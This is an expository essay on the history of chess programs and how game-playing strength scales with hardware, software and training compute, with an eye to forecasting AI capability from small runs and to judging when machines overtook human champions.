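Hippke reported that Stockfish 13 was 941 rating points stronger than Rebel on modern hardware, give or take 63. Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3630 on that hardware, so Rebel's rating there should be 3630 − 941 = 2689, which is 274 points higher than on the Pentium. The gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern machine was 1,215 points, of which faster hardware accounts for 274 (23%) and better software for 941 (77%). Before the experiment, Hippke had predicted that software would account for 70%, give or take 10 percentage points.

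The games measured only the 941 points. The 274 points credited to hardware were calculated by subtraction, so an error in either published rating changes them by the same amount. Rebel's 2415 comes from the Swedish list, and Hippke also quotes a rating of 3544 for Stockfish 13 from what appears to be the same list. Using that rating reduces the hardware's contribution to 188 points, or 17%. Stockfish's 3630 rating also applies to 17.5 million positions per move, but the time limits Hippke describes allow only about 3 million. A lower rating for Stockfish at that speed would reduce the hardware's contribution further.

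Other evidence suggests that 274 points is too low for the increase in speed that Hippke assumed. Hippke assumed a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings, which works out to only 36 points per doubling, and attributed the small gain to diminishing returns. But *time odds matches* (2021), which tested programs against copies of themselves given more time, found that Schröder's later program ProDeo gained 88 to 127 points per doubling.

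The factor of 200 may be wrong. It is based on the assumption that Rebel searched 90,000 positions per move on the Pentium. At the Swedish list's pace of three minutes per move, that is 500 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 6,200 a second on a slower Pentium.

### Why the shares depend on the order

Hippke's calculation upgrades the hardware first and then the software. Reversing the order usually gives different shares for hardware and software. The ratings of Stockfish 8 at various speeds make it possible to try both orders, with the same numbers of positions per move that Hippke used for Rebel.

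| Program | 90,000 positions per move | 17.5 million positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish 8 | About 2870 | 3302 |

The total gain from the top left to the bottom right is 887 points. If the hardware improves first, it adds 274 points to Rebel, or 31% of the total. If the software improves first, it adds about 455 points, and the faster hardware then adds about 430 points to Stockfish, or 49%. Hardware's share depends on the order because faster hardware adds more points to the newer program. Christiano's third cause, adaptation to bigger computers, would produce a difference of this kind. An error of about 150 points in aligning the two rating lists would remove the difference, so the amounts are uncertain.

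Hardware's share of progress also depends on the period studied. Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from about eight years later, when a good home processor was about eight times as fast. Running Stockfish 3 with eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on a general rating list and 631 in the Stockfish project's own tests, so Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress. But both gaps were measured at comparable speeds, so they already exclude the hardware's contribution. Total progress is therefore the gap plus the 189 points, and hardware's share is 23% to 33%.

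Measuring progress in compute instead of rating points changes the shares again. Stockfish 13 played as well with 20,000 positions per move as Rebel did with 16 million, so at that level of play the newer software needed to search only 1/800 as many positions. If hardware became 200 times faster over the same period, software contributed 9.6 of the 17.2 doublings, or 56%, compared with 77% in rating points. Hippke likewise concluded that no fixed percentage is a good answer. Hardware's share of the progress in chess depends on the programs, the period, the unit and the order of the upgrades, so any estimate needs to specify all four.

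### Hardware overhang in chess

Hardware overhang is the extra ability that better software could get from existing hardware. Hippke estimates that chess in the 1990s had an overhang of about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. Hippke first estimated that a home computer running Stockfish 8 could have played at the world champion's level in 1994, and later put the date at 1997. With the programs available at the time, home computers reached that level around 2006.

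An estimate of how much compute a threshold requires therefore applies to a particular kind of program. Thompson's estimate of 12 or 13 plies fitted Deep Blue, but with better software, a much smaller machine could have matched Deep Blue, and millions of people already had such machines at home when it won. This matters for any safeguard that depends on dangerous abilities requiring rare and expensive computers.

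Software continued to improve rapidly after 2005. In a 2025 forum discussion, *The future of computer chess*, a participant posted a match between Fruit 2.1, one of the best programs of 2005, and a version of Stockfish from April 2020. Stockfish won easily on the same hardware, even though Fruit had a thousand times as much time. Ronald de Man, another participant, estimated that a single processor core became less than ten times faster in those fifteen years.

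Christopher Whittington objected that faster machines with more memory had made the better software possible, and that earlier programmers could not have run it. De Man replied that his own computer had two gigabytes of memory in 2005, far more than Stockfish needed. Memory tests support de Man's reply, at least for machines of that period. Stockfish 15.1 stores positions it has already analyzed in a table. According to *Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish measurements, cutting this table from 64 megabytes to 1 weakened the program by 48 points in fast games, and cutting it from 256 megabytes to 1 weakened it by 95 points in games four times as long. Those losses are small compared with an overhang of several hundred points. On home computers of the early 1990s, the program itself might have been harder to fit in memory than its table, but Hippke's simulation did not test that.

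Whittington's objection is stronger when it concerns how programmers developed the software. John Kominek's *The future of computer chess* points out that the Stockfish team uses what is effectively a supercomputer cluster to build a program for laptops and phones. The team judges small changes by playing huge numbers of fast games, which nobody could have done in 1997. Stockfish could have run on 1997 computers, but its developers could not have produced it with them, so part of the overhang was out of reach until computers improved.

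Neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from examples, narrow the overhang further. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Hippke remarked that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a large network, loses more strength on slow hardware than traditional programs do. It needs few positions but much calculation for each. In Meloni's test it reached a rating of about 3000 with only 100 positions per move, but it searched roughly a thousand times slower than Stockfish, even with a good graphics card. Stockfish has used a much smaller network since version 12. This network was no better than the hand-written evaluation it replaced when the program searched very few positions per move, but at very high counts the older evaluation needed 16 times as many positions to play equally well. Improvements of this kind add most on fast machines and would have helped little on a 1994 computer.

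### The shape of the curve today

A plot of rating against the logarithm of compute forms a stretched S over a wide enough range. Uri Blass's *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes* describes measurements in which doubling Stockfish's search from 100 positions to 200 added only 40 points. The gain from doubling grew to 286 points at around 6,000 positions and shrank to about 28 at 51 million, though the last figure comes from only 100 games. These results support Haworth's suggestion that extra search becomes more valuable at first.

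Kominek (2025) plotted such curves for five versions of Stockfish. The steepest part of the curve became steeper with each newer version, from 100 points per doubling for Stockfish 1.31 to 319 for Stockfish 16. Newer versions reach a high rating with very little search and have less to gain from further search.

At equal thinking times, stronger programs benefit less from more time. In *time odds matches*, Fruit 2.1 gained 112 points from having 16 seconds per move instead of 8, while Stockfish 14 gained 24. Fruit drew 44% of its games against itself and Stockfish drew 89%. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, asserted that the best programs now gain almost nothing from doubled speed. De Man answered that if doubling the time adds nothing, then halving it loses no strength, and one could go on halving forever. Both can be right, since a program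 that gains almost nothing from extra time at tournament pace can still lose a great deal from halving when it has only milliseconds.

Draws also hide continued improvement. In tests listed in *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 72 points in games from balanced openings. When Stockfish 14 had eight times as long to think, the lead shrank to 7 points. The programs played each opening twice with colors reversed, and about 92% of these pairs ended level, but Stockfish 17 won three times as many of the rest as it lost. From openings that favor one side, its lead under the same time handicap was 46 points. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long to match the newer version in fast games, and about 16 times as long in slower ones. The latest release, Stockfish 19 (2026), gained up to 44 points over its predecessor, so software is still improving, although ratings have less and less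 room to show it.

Estimates of the highest possible rating vary widely. Laskos fitted a curve to the Houdini results and extended it to unlimited thinking time, which gave a ceiling of about 4870. He also offered a rule of thumb for the gain from a doubling at N positions per move:

gain ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

These gains shrink quickly enough that infinitely many doublings would add a finite total. Another forum member added up the gains and got a ceiling of 4540 to 4590, about 300 points below the first estimate from the same data. In a later discussion, Laskos suggested that Komodo would stop improving at 3700 to 3800, and then withdrew some of his general statements about such limits.

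Frederic Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues for a ceiling near 4000. Like Regan, he reasons that a strong enough player can draw against any opponent. This supports a ceiling, but the figure of 4000 is his guess. Kominek also reached about 4000, from his measured curves, and explained why the number depends on the test. Once two programs make only about one mistake per thousand moves, they draw nearly all their games. Openings that favor one side make mistakes more likely to decide the game and could raise the ceiling to perhaps 4500, while balanced openings lower it.

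All these ceilings are far above the best humans. Around Kasparov's rating of 2850, each doubling added about 105 points to Stockfish 8 on average, and its gains fell below 40 points only after it had passed 3200. The severe flattening that developers see today therefore did not delay chess programs in surpassing the best humans.

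## Experiments that train game-playing networks with increasing compute

The experiments described so far varied how much a finished program calculates before each move. For programs that learn a game, researchers can also vary the amount of compute used in training. Experiments that do so are closer to the situation of an AI company that wants to predict from small training runs how capable a large model will be.

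### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind's AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and no examples of human play. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes the training cycle:

1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by the results of many sampled continuations. AlphaZero does not play these out to the end, but takes the network's estimate of the last position reached.
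2. For each position, the program records how often the search tried each move and, once the game is over, who won.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move toward the search's counts and its estimates toward the actual results.
4. The adjusted network guides the next round of games.

At each step of a continuation, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

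Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network assigns to it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The second term favors moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the network ranks a move that wins a pawn highest. The search may find a dangerous reply and switch to a safer move. Training then teaches the network to rank the safer move highest before any search, so the next search starts from a better guess.

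Braun trained a chess network this way in two and a half days, on eight consumer graphics cards rented for $43. With 100,000 searches per move, it reached a rating of about 3250 on a scale based on Stockfish 13. Without search, the same network was rated 1658. Going from 100 searches per move to 1,000 added 469 points, and the next two tenfold increases added 189 and 137, so returns diminish as they do for Stockfish.

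### Jones's experiment with Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how training compute affects playing strength in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells until one connects two opposite sides of the board. Hex has no draws, and changing the board size changes its difficulty.

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying their width, depth and length of training. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks and rated them in roughly 700 million games. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones set the rating of perfect play to zero. For each amount of training compute, he took the best rating that any network reached.

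The resulting curve has the same shape on every board. It is flat at the level of random play, rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. Where it rises, ten times the compute adds about 500 points. Each cell added to the board's side multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board takes about 100,000 times as much as a 3×3 board.

Two of Jones's other figures do not match his fitted curve. He writes that each increase in board size quadruples the compute networks need to start improving on random play, and adds 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play. His fitted parameters imply that the compute doubles and the gap grows by 270 points. The 270-point figure agrees better with the 2,000-point gap he gives for the 9×9 board.

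Jones also fitted the curve to results from small boards only and compared its predictions with the results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error shrank exponentially as he included more small boards. Working from small boards saves a lot of compute, since a 6×6 board needs about 340 times less than a 9×9 board. The test was somewhat easier than a real forecast, because Jones chose the shape of the curve after trying several on the finished results.

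Compute in training can replace compute during play. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move and found that ten times the training compute allowed about fifteen times less search for the same rating, down to the minimum of one position. This surprised him, because he had expected improving play through search to take much less compute than improving it through training. He suggests that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. The exchange also works in reverse, so users can make a trained program stronger by letting it search more.

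Jones found no "spikes", or sudden rises in strength at a particular amount of compute or board size. A spike might have meant that a network had learned some key insight. He cautions that the absence of spikes could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. His method would also tend to hide small spikes, because a curve drawn through the best of many networks smooths over irregularities in any one of them.

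Jones noticed that a network with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. He suggests that perhaps each network has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the player with the better strategy wins. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a paper on AI agents, notes that independent sampling like this gains exactly 400 rating points for every tenfold increase in compute. Jones measured 500, or 600 when he rated the networks only by their games against a single top player. At 500 points per tenfold increase, doubling the compute gives an expected score of 70%, somewhat more than the two-thirds that independent sampling predicts.

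### The same law in other games

Neumann and Gros ran similar experiments with Connect Four, in which players drop tokens into a grid to line up four, and Pentago, in which they line up five on a board with rotating quarters. Playing strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both games, even though a Connect Four position offers at most 7 moves and a Pentago position up to 288. When every network was trained enough, strength grew as the number of adjustable parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Both trends held until the networks approached perfect play.

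Dividing the compute exponent by the size exponent gives about 0.63, the power at which the best network size grows with compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a network roughly four times as large. By this rule AlphaZero's networks were too small, perhaps by a factor of 100, although Neumann and Gros warn that the rule may not apply to chess and Go.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, researchers at Google DeepMind fitted a law to small runs and then checked it on a run in the same game that used much more compute, which neither Jones nor Neumann and Gros did. They used Starpilot and Craftax, two single-player games that generate new levels automatically. To obtain ratings, they gave every pair of trained players the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win.

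| Game | Study | Rating gain from ten times the training compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Jones | 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 59% |
| Starpilot | *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* | 241 | 60% |
| Craftax | *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* | 224 | 60% |

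Nobody has established why Hex differs so much from the other games. Neumann and Gros suggest that the cause may be the game or the design of the networks, since Jones varied network depth and they did not. A developer moving to a new game could therefore expect a straight line, but would have to measure its slope.

At ten times the compute of the largest run used for fitting, the predicted ratings were 41 points too high in Starpilot and 45 too low in Craftax. At a hundred times the compute, they were about 80 points too high in both. An 80-point error is equivalent to misjudging the compute by slightly more than a factor of two, which is small compared with a hundredfold extrapolation. In Craftax, however, the last tenfold increase added only about 120 points for networks of the recommended size, roughly half the fitted rate, so the trend may have begun to flatten.

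The average score in each game extrapolated much worse than the rating did, and in Craftax a straight line did not fit the scores even over the small runs. Training loss, the error that a network's training tries to reduce, is also an unreliable guide to strength. Neumann and Gros found that loss on positions from a perfect solver predicted strength poorly, and Braun's system once replaced its current network with one about 270 points weaker because the new one had a lower loss. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, guarded against such mistakes by accepting a new network only if it won 55% of its games against the old one.

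### Why the law arises, and where it breaks

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros looked for the cause in how often positions occur. Every game begins from the same position, and the possibilities multiply with each move, so a few early positions recur often while most later ones are rare. When they ranked positions by frequency, the frequency of the nth most common position was proportional to 1/n^α, with α between 0.8 and 1. This pattern is known as Zipf's law, which also describes the frequencies of words.

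According to one theory of language models, a network learns separate small tasks, starting with the most common. A larger network learns more of these tasks, but each additional one comes up less often and so helps less. These many small gains add up to a smooth curve.

AlphaZero's networks partly fit this account. They made smaller errors on common positions than on rare ones, even though the common positions come early in the game and are much harder to calculate. When Neumann and Gros varied how randomly moves were chosen, both the distribution of positions and the scaling exponent changed. But the theory's formula does not apply here. It has the loss falling as network size to the power −(α − 1), so larger networks would do no better when α is 1 or less. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that the rating law is not yet fully explained.

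They also found that the law fails in checkers and in Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds. In both games, ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings in Oware, so perfect play does not explain the decline.

In both games, players remove pieces until few are left, so many different games end in the same nearly empty positions. The largest Oware networks became better at these endings, which a search can easily solve anyway, but during training they forgot some of what they had learned about openings. Neumann and Gros think this forgetting caused the decline, but they have not proved it. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller networks would have predicted further gains.

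Scaling in Craftax was also irregular, though less so. A larger network performed better at one training budget, a smaller one at three times that budget, and the larger one again at ten times. In between, the players had stopped fighting enemies and learned to enter a dungeon instead, and replacing one skill with another took no extra network capacity. The researchers concluded that a single scaling law may not hold for every environment.

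### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks without self-play. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess, had Stockfish 16 estimate the value of every legal move in every position, and trained networks to reproduce the resulting 15 billion estimates. The program rates each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one, without searching ahead.

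| Network size, in millions of parameters | Rating in a tournament between programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270 | 2299 | 95.4% |

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that strong chess from this kind of training emerges only with enough data and a large enough network. The ratings in the table show no sudden jump as networks grow. They rise by 234 points when the network becomes 15 times larger, and by another 40 when it then doubles in size. Data was a limit at 10,000 games, where networks of 7 million parameters or more began to memorize their examples. This problem disappeared with 100,000 games.

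The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess in blitz, where each player has a few minutes. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, and some readers disputed the term "grandmaster-level". They pointed out that Lichess ratings are higher than FIDE's, by one estimate 200 to 300 points, and that the program's opponents may have been unusual because they had to seek it out. One of the developers replied that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and lost only 2 of 365 games. The critic who had pressed the point accepted this.

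This result is good evidence of grandmaster strength at blitz. It is little evidence of strength in slower games, where a human opponent benefits from extra time and a program without search does not. The program also had some help from Stockfish. When its five best moves all seemed certain to win and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, it played the one Stockfish rated highest, because on its own it sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to win.

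Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated 2299, which is 596 points lower than its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions, while programs play on; people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

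### Sudden skills under a smooth curve

A network's rating can rise smoothly while its chess knowledge changes abruptly. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined networks saved during a run of a million training steps. They tested whether a linear formula could predict human chess concepts, such as king safety, from each network's internal activity.

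Many concepts became readable at about the same time, around step 32,000. Piece values began to influence the network's evaluation of positions at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from step 32,000. Until step 25,000, the network gave all opening moves roughly equal probability. Within about 10,000 more steps, or 1% of the run, it adopted the most popular human first move, advancing the king's pawn two squares.

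That percentage makes the change look more sudden than it was. Going from 25,000 steps to 35,000 takes 40% more training, which is about half a doubling, and rating gains track doublings of training. The network was also improving quickly overall in this period. In matches from openings selected by the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, the version at 64,000 steps was about 350 points stronger than the version at 32,000, and the next doubling added about 140. The tested versions are too far apart in training to show whether the rating jumped when the concepts appeared.

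Even after training, the network's preferred moves depended partly on chance. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with different random starting values and compared the networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different reply nearly as high a probability. Chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good, so a forecast of playing strength could have been right for all four networks without predicting which reply each would prefer.

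In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues tested the best of Jones's Hex networks in positions where it could win only by using a particular pattern of connected cells. The network's results began to improve about halfway through training, and the search found the patterns before the network had learned them. By the end of training, it could use all the patterns that help a player connect. But in a quarter of the tests for useless moves, it still filled cells that could no longer affect the result. Jones's smooth curve therefore includes skills that the network learned late and a weakness that it never fully lost.

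### AlphaGo Zero by the calendar and by compute

Within days, AlphaGo Zero rose from random play to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the professional Lee Sedol. Such a rise can look like a leap even if each doubling of compute adds the same number of rating points. A run on fixed hardware uses compute at a constant rate, so the program would gain as much between the first hour and the second as between the 36th and the 72nd. Three days contain about six doublings after the first hour, and half of them are over within eight and a half hours. Plotted against time, the rating would shoot up and then seem to stall, even though it would be a straight line against the logarithm of compute.

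Neumann and Gros point out that the published training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have long, nearly flat tails. They see these as a sign that the networks were too small for the compute used to train them, and both explanations may apply. Either way, how many days the progress takes depends mainly on how many machines the developer uses. DeepMind could watch the program improve hour by hour, but an outsider who saw only the finished program would have seen a jump.

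### What small runs leave out

A developer who keeps to one game and one training method can predict strength well from small runs, but the predictions do not extend to a new method. In the best test so far, they were accurate to within about 80 points at a hundred times the compute. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a method called KLENT with AlphaZero on the full-size Go board. With the same budget of simulated play for training, KLENT's player won every game. Extending AlphaZero's curve would not have shown that a better method was available. Braun likewise attributes most of the progress across five successive chess projects to changes in design, data and efficiency.

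Small runs also do not show where humans are on the curve, because neither Jones nor the DeepMind researchers included human players. Even games against people can leave a wide margin of uncertainty. Ruoss and colleagues' network has two Lichess ratings that differ by 596 points, which would correspond to 16 times the training compute at the rate Jones found for Hex and about 500 times at the rate for Connect Four.

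## The historical record in chess

Experiments that vary one setting of a program measure how its strength grows, but only games against people show when machines overtook the best humans. Programs have played in human tournaments since 1967. Their ratings from before then are close to guesses, and even Deep Blue played too few games for a reliable rating.

### From beginner to grandmaster

Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704, from about 1957, was one of the first that could play a complete game. AI Impacts gives it a rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner. The figure comes from a chart that the roboticist Hans Moravec published without naming his sources. Another chart, also unsourced, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950.

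The evidence is better for the period after programs began entering human tournaments. Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT, had a rating of 1529 at the end of 1968, close to the average for members of the US Chess Federation. Chess 4.6, from Northwestern University, reached 2040 by 1978. In 1981, Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer, became the first program with a master's rating. Hitech passed 2400 in 1988.

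In November 1988, Deep Thought became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament when it defeated Bent Larsen of Denmark. It shared first place in the tournament, which had a strong field. Hitech had won a short match against the grandmaster Arnold Denker two months earlier, but Denker's rating was by then only 2300. Hsu (1999), who led the design of Deep Thought, reports that it had a rating above 2650 over 25 consecutive games. American ratings ran about 100 points above FIDE's, and Regan gives the machine a rating of 2552, just above the grandmaster threshold.

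The date when computers reached a given human level in chess depends on the speed of play, because they succeeded much earlier in fast games. Hsu dates the first computer win over a grandmaster in blitz to 1977, eleven years before the first at tournament speed. In 1998, the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, by 5–3 in a match of mostly fast games, but Anand won the two games at tournament speed by 1½–½.

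Regan checked the early ratings using the quality of the players' moves instead of their game results. The program Rybka 3 evaluated each player's moves, and a statistical model trained on human games converted their quality into a rating. The margins below are two standard errors.

| Year | Program | Rating from results | Regan's estimate from moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2040 (version 4.6) | 2120 ± 490 |
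| 1983 | Belle | 2363 in the US Open | 2180 ± 300 |
| 1988 | Hitech | Above 2400 | 2495 ± 270 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2552 | 2780 ± 230 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | None | 2850 ± 190 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | None | 2985 ± 160 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4 | 2898 in one tournament | 2905 ± 165 |

Regan concludes that the early ratings were basically right. The two columns agree, but a margin of 490 points either way covers everything from a club player to a strong grandmaster. The method also measures how closely a player's moves resemble Rybka's, and Regan warns that it probably stops distinguishing between players at some rating below 3100.

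The same gradual rise appears in games against people at the Harvard Cup, an annual event where programs played strong American players. The programs took 16% of the points in 1989, 25% in 1991 and 35% in 1995. Under the Elo formula, these scores imply that their rating deficit shrank from about 290 points to 110. The 1989 figure is rough because that event had only 16 games.

### Deep Blue and the matches that followed

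Garry Kasparov beat Deep Thought 2–0 in 1989. Its successor, Deep Blue, won the first game of a six-game match against him in 1996, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer at tournament speed. The match was level after four games. Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses, according to Hsu, and won the last two.

Hsu's team concluded that speed alone was not enough. For the 1997 rematch, they put as much chess knowledge as they could onto the machine's 480 special chips and made its evaluation adjustable so they could correct weaknesses between games. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue searched about 12 plies ahead in ordinary lines and up to about 40 in forcing ones. Thompson had estimated that a challenger would need to search about 12 plies ahead.

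Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch against Kasparov 3½–2½, with two wins, three draws and a loss. That score corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points, but with only six games, the 95% range runs from roughly 140 points below Kasparov to 310 above him. Over the two matches, Kasparov scored 6½ points out of 12. Regan estimates Kasparov's 1997 moves at 2585, well under his usual level, though with a margin of error of 260 points. IBM refused another match and dismantled the machine, so nobody could collect more games.

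The next three matches against past or present world champions were all drawn. The programs now ran on computers anyone could buy. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and in 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with another version of Fritz. Kramnik had some help from the rules, because the programmers had to stop changing Fritz before the match and he practiced against a copy for months, whereas Kasparov had been unable to study Deep Blue's recent games in 1997.

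Results became one-sided soon afterwards. In 2004 a team of three programs beat three strong players, including former FIDE champion Ruslan Ponomariov, by 8½–3½, and in 2005 programs beat three former FIDE champions 8–4. Hydra, a machine with special hardware, beat the world's seventh-ranked player, Michael Adams, 5½–½ in 2005. Ponomariov's win over Fritz on 21 November 2005 is the last known human victory over a top program under normal tournament conditions. A year later Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2. Kramnik drew four games and lost two, one of them by overlooking checkmate on the next move. No major match on equal terms has followed.

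### The Swedish rating list

Matches against champions are too rare to show whether progress was steady. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which drew on thousands of games between programs, gives a continuous record from 1984. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the top program's rating at the end of each year up to 2018, assumes a straight-line trend, and finds no sudden jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the trend rate.

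The largest exception came in 2008. The leading rating had risen by an average of 57 points a year since 1984, and it then jumped from 2935 to 3238 in one year. By AI Impacts' formula, the discontinuity is

(3238 − 2935) / 57 − 1 ≈ 4 years

The association began testing some programs on a much faster computer at the same time as Rybka 3 replaced an earlier version of Rybka at the top of the list. AI Impacts quotes an earlier analysis by Katja Grace, who noted that the average program on the list gained about 120 points at that time. Rybka also made a large jump on other rating lists, which had not changed hardware. If the new computer accounts for 120 of the 303 points, the remaining 180 or so amount to a discontinuity of about two years. Regan (2014), in *The New Chess World Champion*, credits part of Rybka's leap to Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tuned its evaluation by testing changes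 in actual games.

The jump made gains arrive earlier but did not start a faster trend. The top rating stayed between 3216 and 3241 until 2013, by which time the earlier trend would have reached about 3275. It then rose to 3573 in 2020. The average gain over the 36 years to 2020 was 54 points a year.

The smoothness of this record depends on which machines the list included. It covered programs on ordinary computers and left out Deep Thought and Deep Blue. In 1988, when Deep Thought had a rating of 2552, the top program on the list had a rating of 1993, and no program on the list passed 2552 until 1999. The leader in 1997 was HIARCS 6, at 2418. Someone extrapolating from home computers that year would have expected Kasparov to stay ahead until about 2005, which was correct for home computers. But IBM had paid for special hardware, and Deep Blue beat him in 1997, about eight years earlier.

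If the list were misaligned with human ratings by 100 points, the date when its programs passed the human record would shift by about two years, but the slope and the size of the jumps would not change.

### Strength and computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, assembled a longer record that includes the special machines. It runs from Bernstein's program to the 2019 world computer championship. They took ratings from games against humans up to 2006 and from games between programs afterwards. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, while the number of positions searched per second grew by 38% a year.

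Plotting rating against speed, they found that ten times the computing power went with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. Their fitted line is

rating = 1078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

The Deep Blue team had planned its hardware on a similar assumption, that each tenfold increase in computing power would add 200 rating points. Computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in rating, and Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% to other causes, such as better algorithms.

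That division gives hardware too much credit. Software improved throughout the same sixty years, so any steady gain from better programs is counted as a gain from faster hardware. Hippke's match between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 on the same computer put software's share of the rating gain at about three-quarters. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on experiments in each field, but in an appendix they also try a stricter test, which relates changes in rating to changes in computing power. In this test, a tenfold increase in computing power adds only 93 points in chess, and computing power explains 3% of the variation. They note that the test captures only immediate effects, whereas programmers may need time to exploit new hardware. The test also uses 82 observations, while the main analysis uses 31, so the two results are hard to compare.

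Individual machines show how much the line leaves out.

| Year | Program | Positions per second | Rating on the fitted line | Rating from results or moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Mac Hack VI | 10 | 1320 | 1529 |
| 1976 | Chess 4.5 | Under 1,500 | Under 1850 | 1722 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 200 million | 3090 | 2850 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | 8 million | 2750 | 2985 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4 | Under 20,000 | Under 2120 | 2898 |

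Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It played at about Deep Blue's level with one ten-thousandth of the speed. Even for the machines that Thompson and colleagues used to fit the line, the typical error is 180 points, or nearly five years of progress at the average rate. Someone who knew the line in advance and correctly guessed how fast future machines would be could still have missed the date of the crossing by several years.

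The speed of the best machine depended partly on how much people chose to spend. Hsu writes that anyone willing to spend the money could have used the same chips to build a machine more than a hundred times faster than Deep Blue. Thompson and colleagues find that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, during the matches with Kasparov, and then fell; programs kept getting stronger even as that cost declined.

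### How long the crossing took

The length of the crossing depends on the events chosen to mark its beginning and end.

| From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A level score before the last game in 1997 | Deep Blue's match victory | One afternoon |
| First tournament win over a grandmaster, 1988 | Match victory over the champion, 1997 | 9 years |
| First tournament-speed win over a reigning champion, 1996 | Last known human win over a top program, 2005 | About 10 years |
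| First tournament win over a grandmaster, 1988 | First list rating above any human's, 2006 | 18 years |
| Beginner level, about 1957 | First list rating above any human's, 2006 | About 49 years |

The third row best fits the definition of the crossing. Ten years is also roughly consistent with the Swedish list. At 54 points a year, gaining the 500 to 800 points between a slight advantage and near-invincibility takes nine to fifteen years.

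The last row is the least certain because Bernstein's program may not have played at beginner level at all. The climb to the top took 38 years if counted from 1968, when Mac Hack VI already had an average player's rating. On either account, machines spent decades within the human range, but the public saw a champion lose in a single afternoon because of how rating gaps turn into match results.

### After the crossing

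Programs continued to improve after people could no longer beat them. By late 2014, Regan put Komodo, then the strongest program, at nearly 3300, almost 450 points above any human. He thought it would be only 100 to 250 points weaker on a laptop or phone. Leela Chess Zero was first on the last Swedish rating list, at the end of 2023, with 3586.

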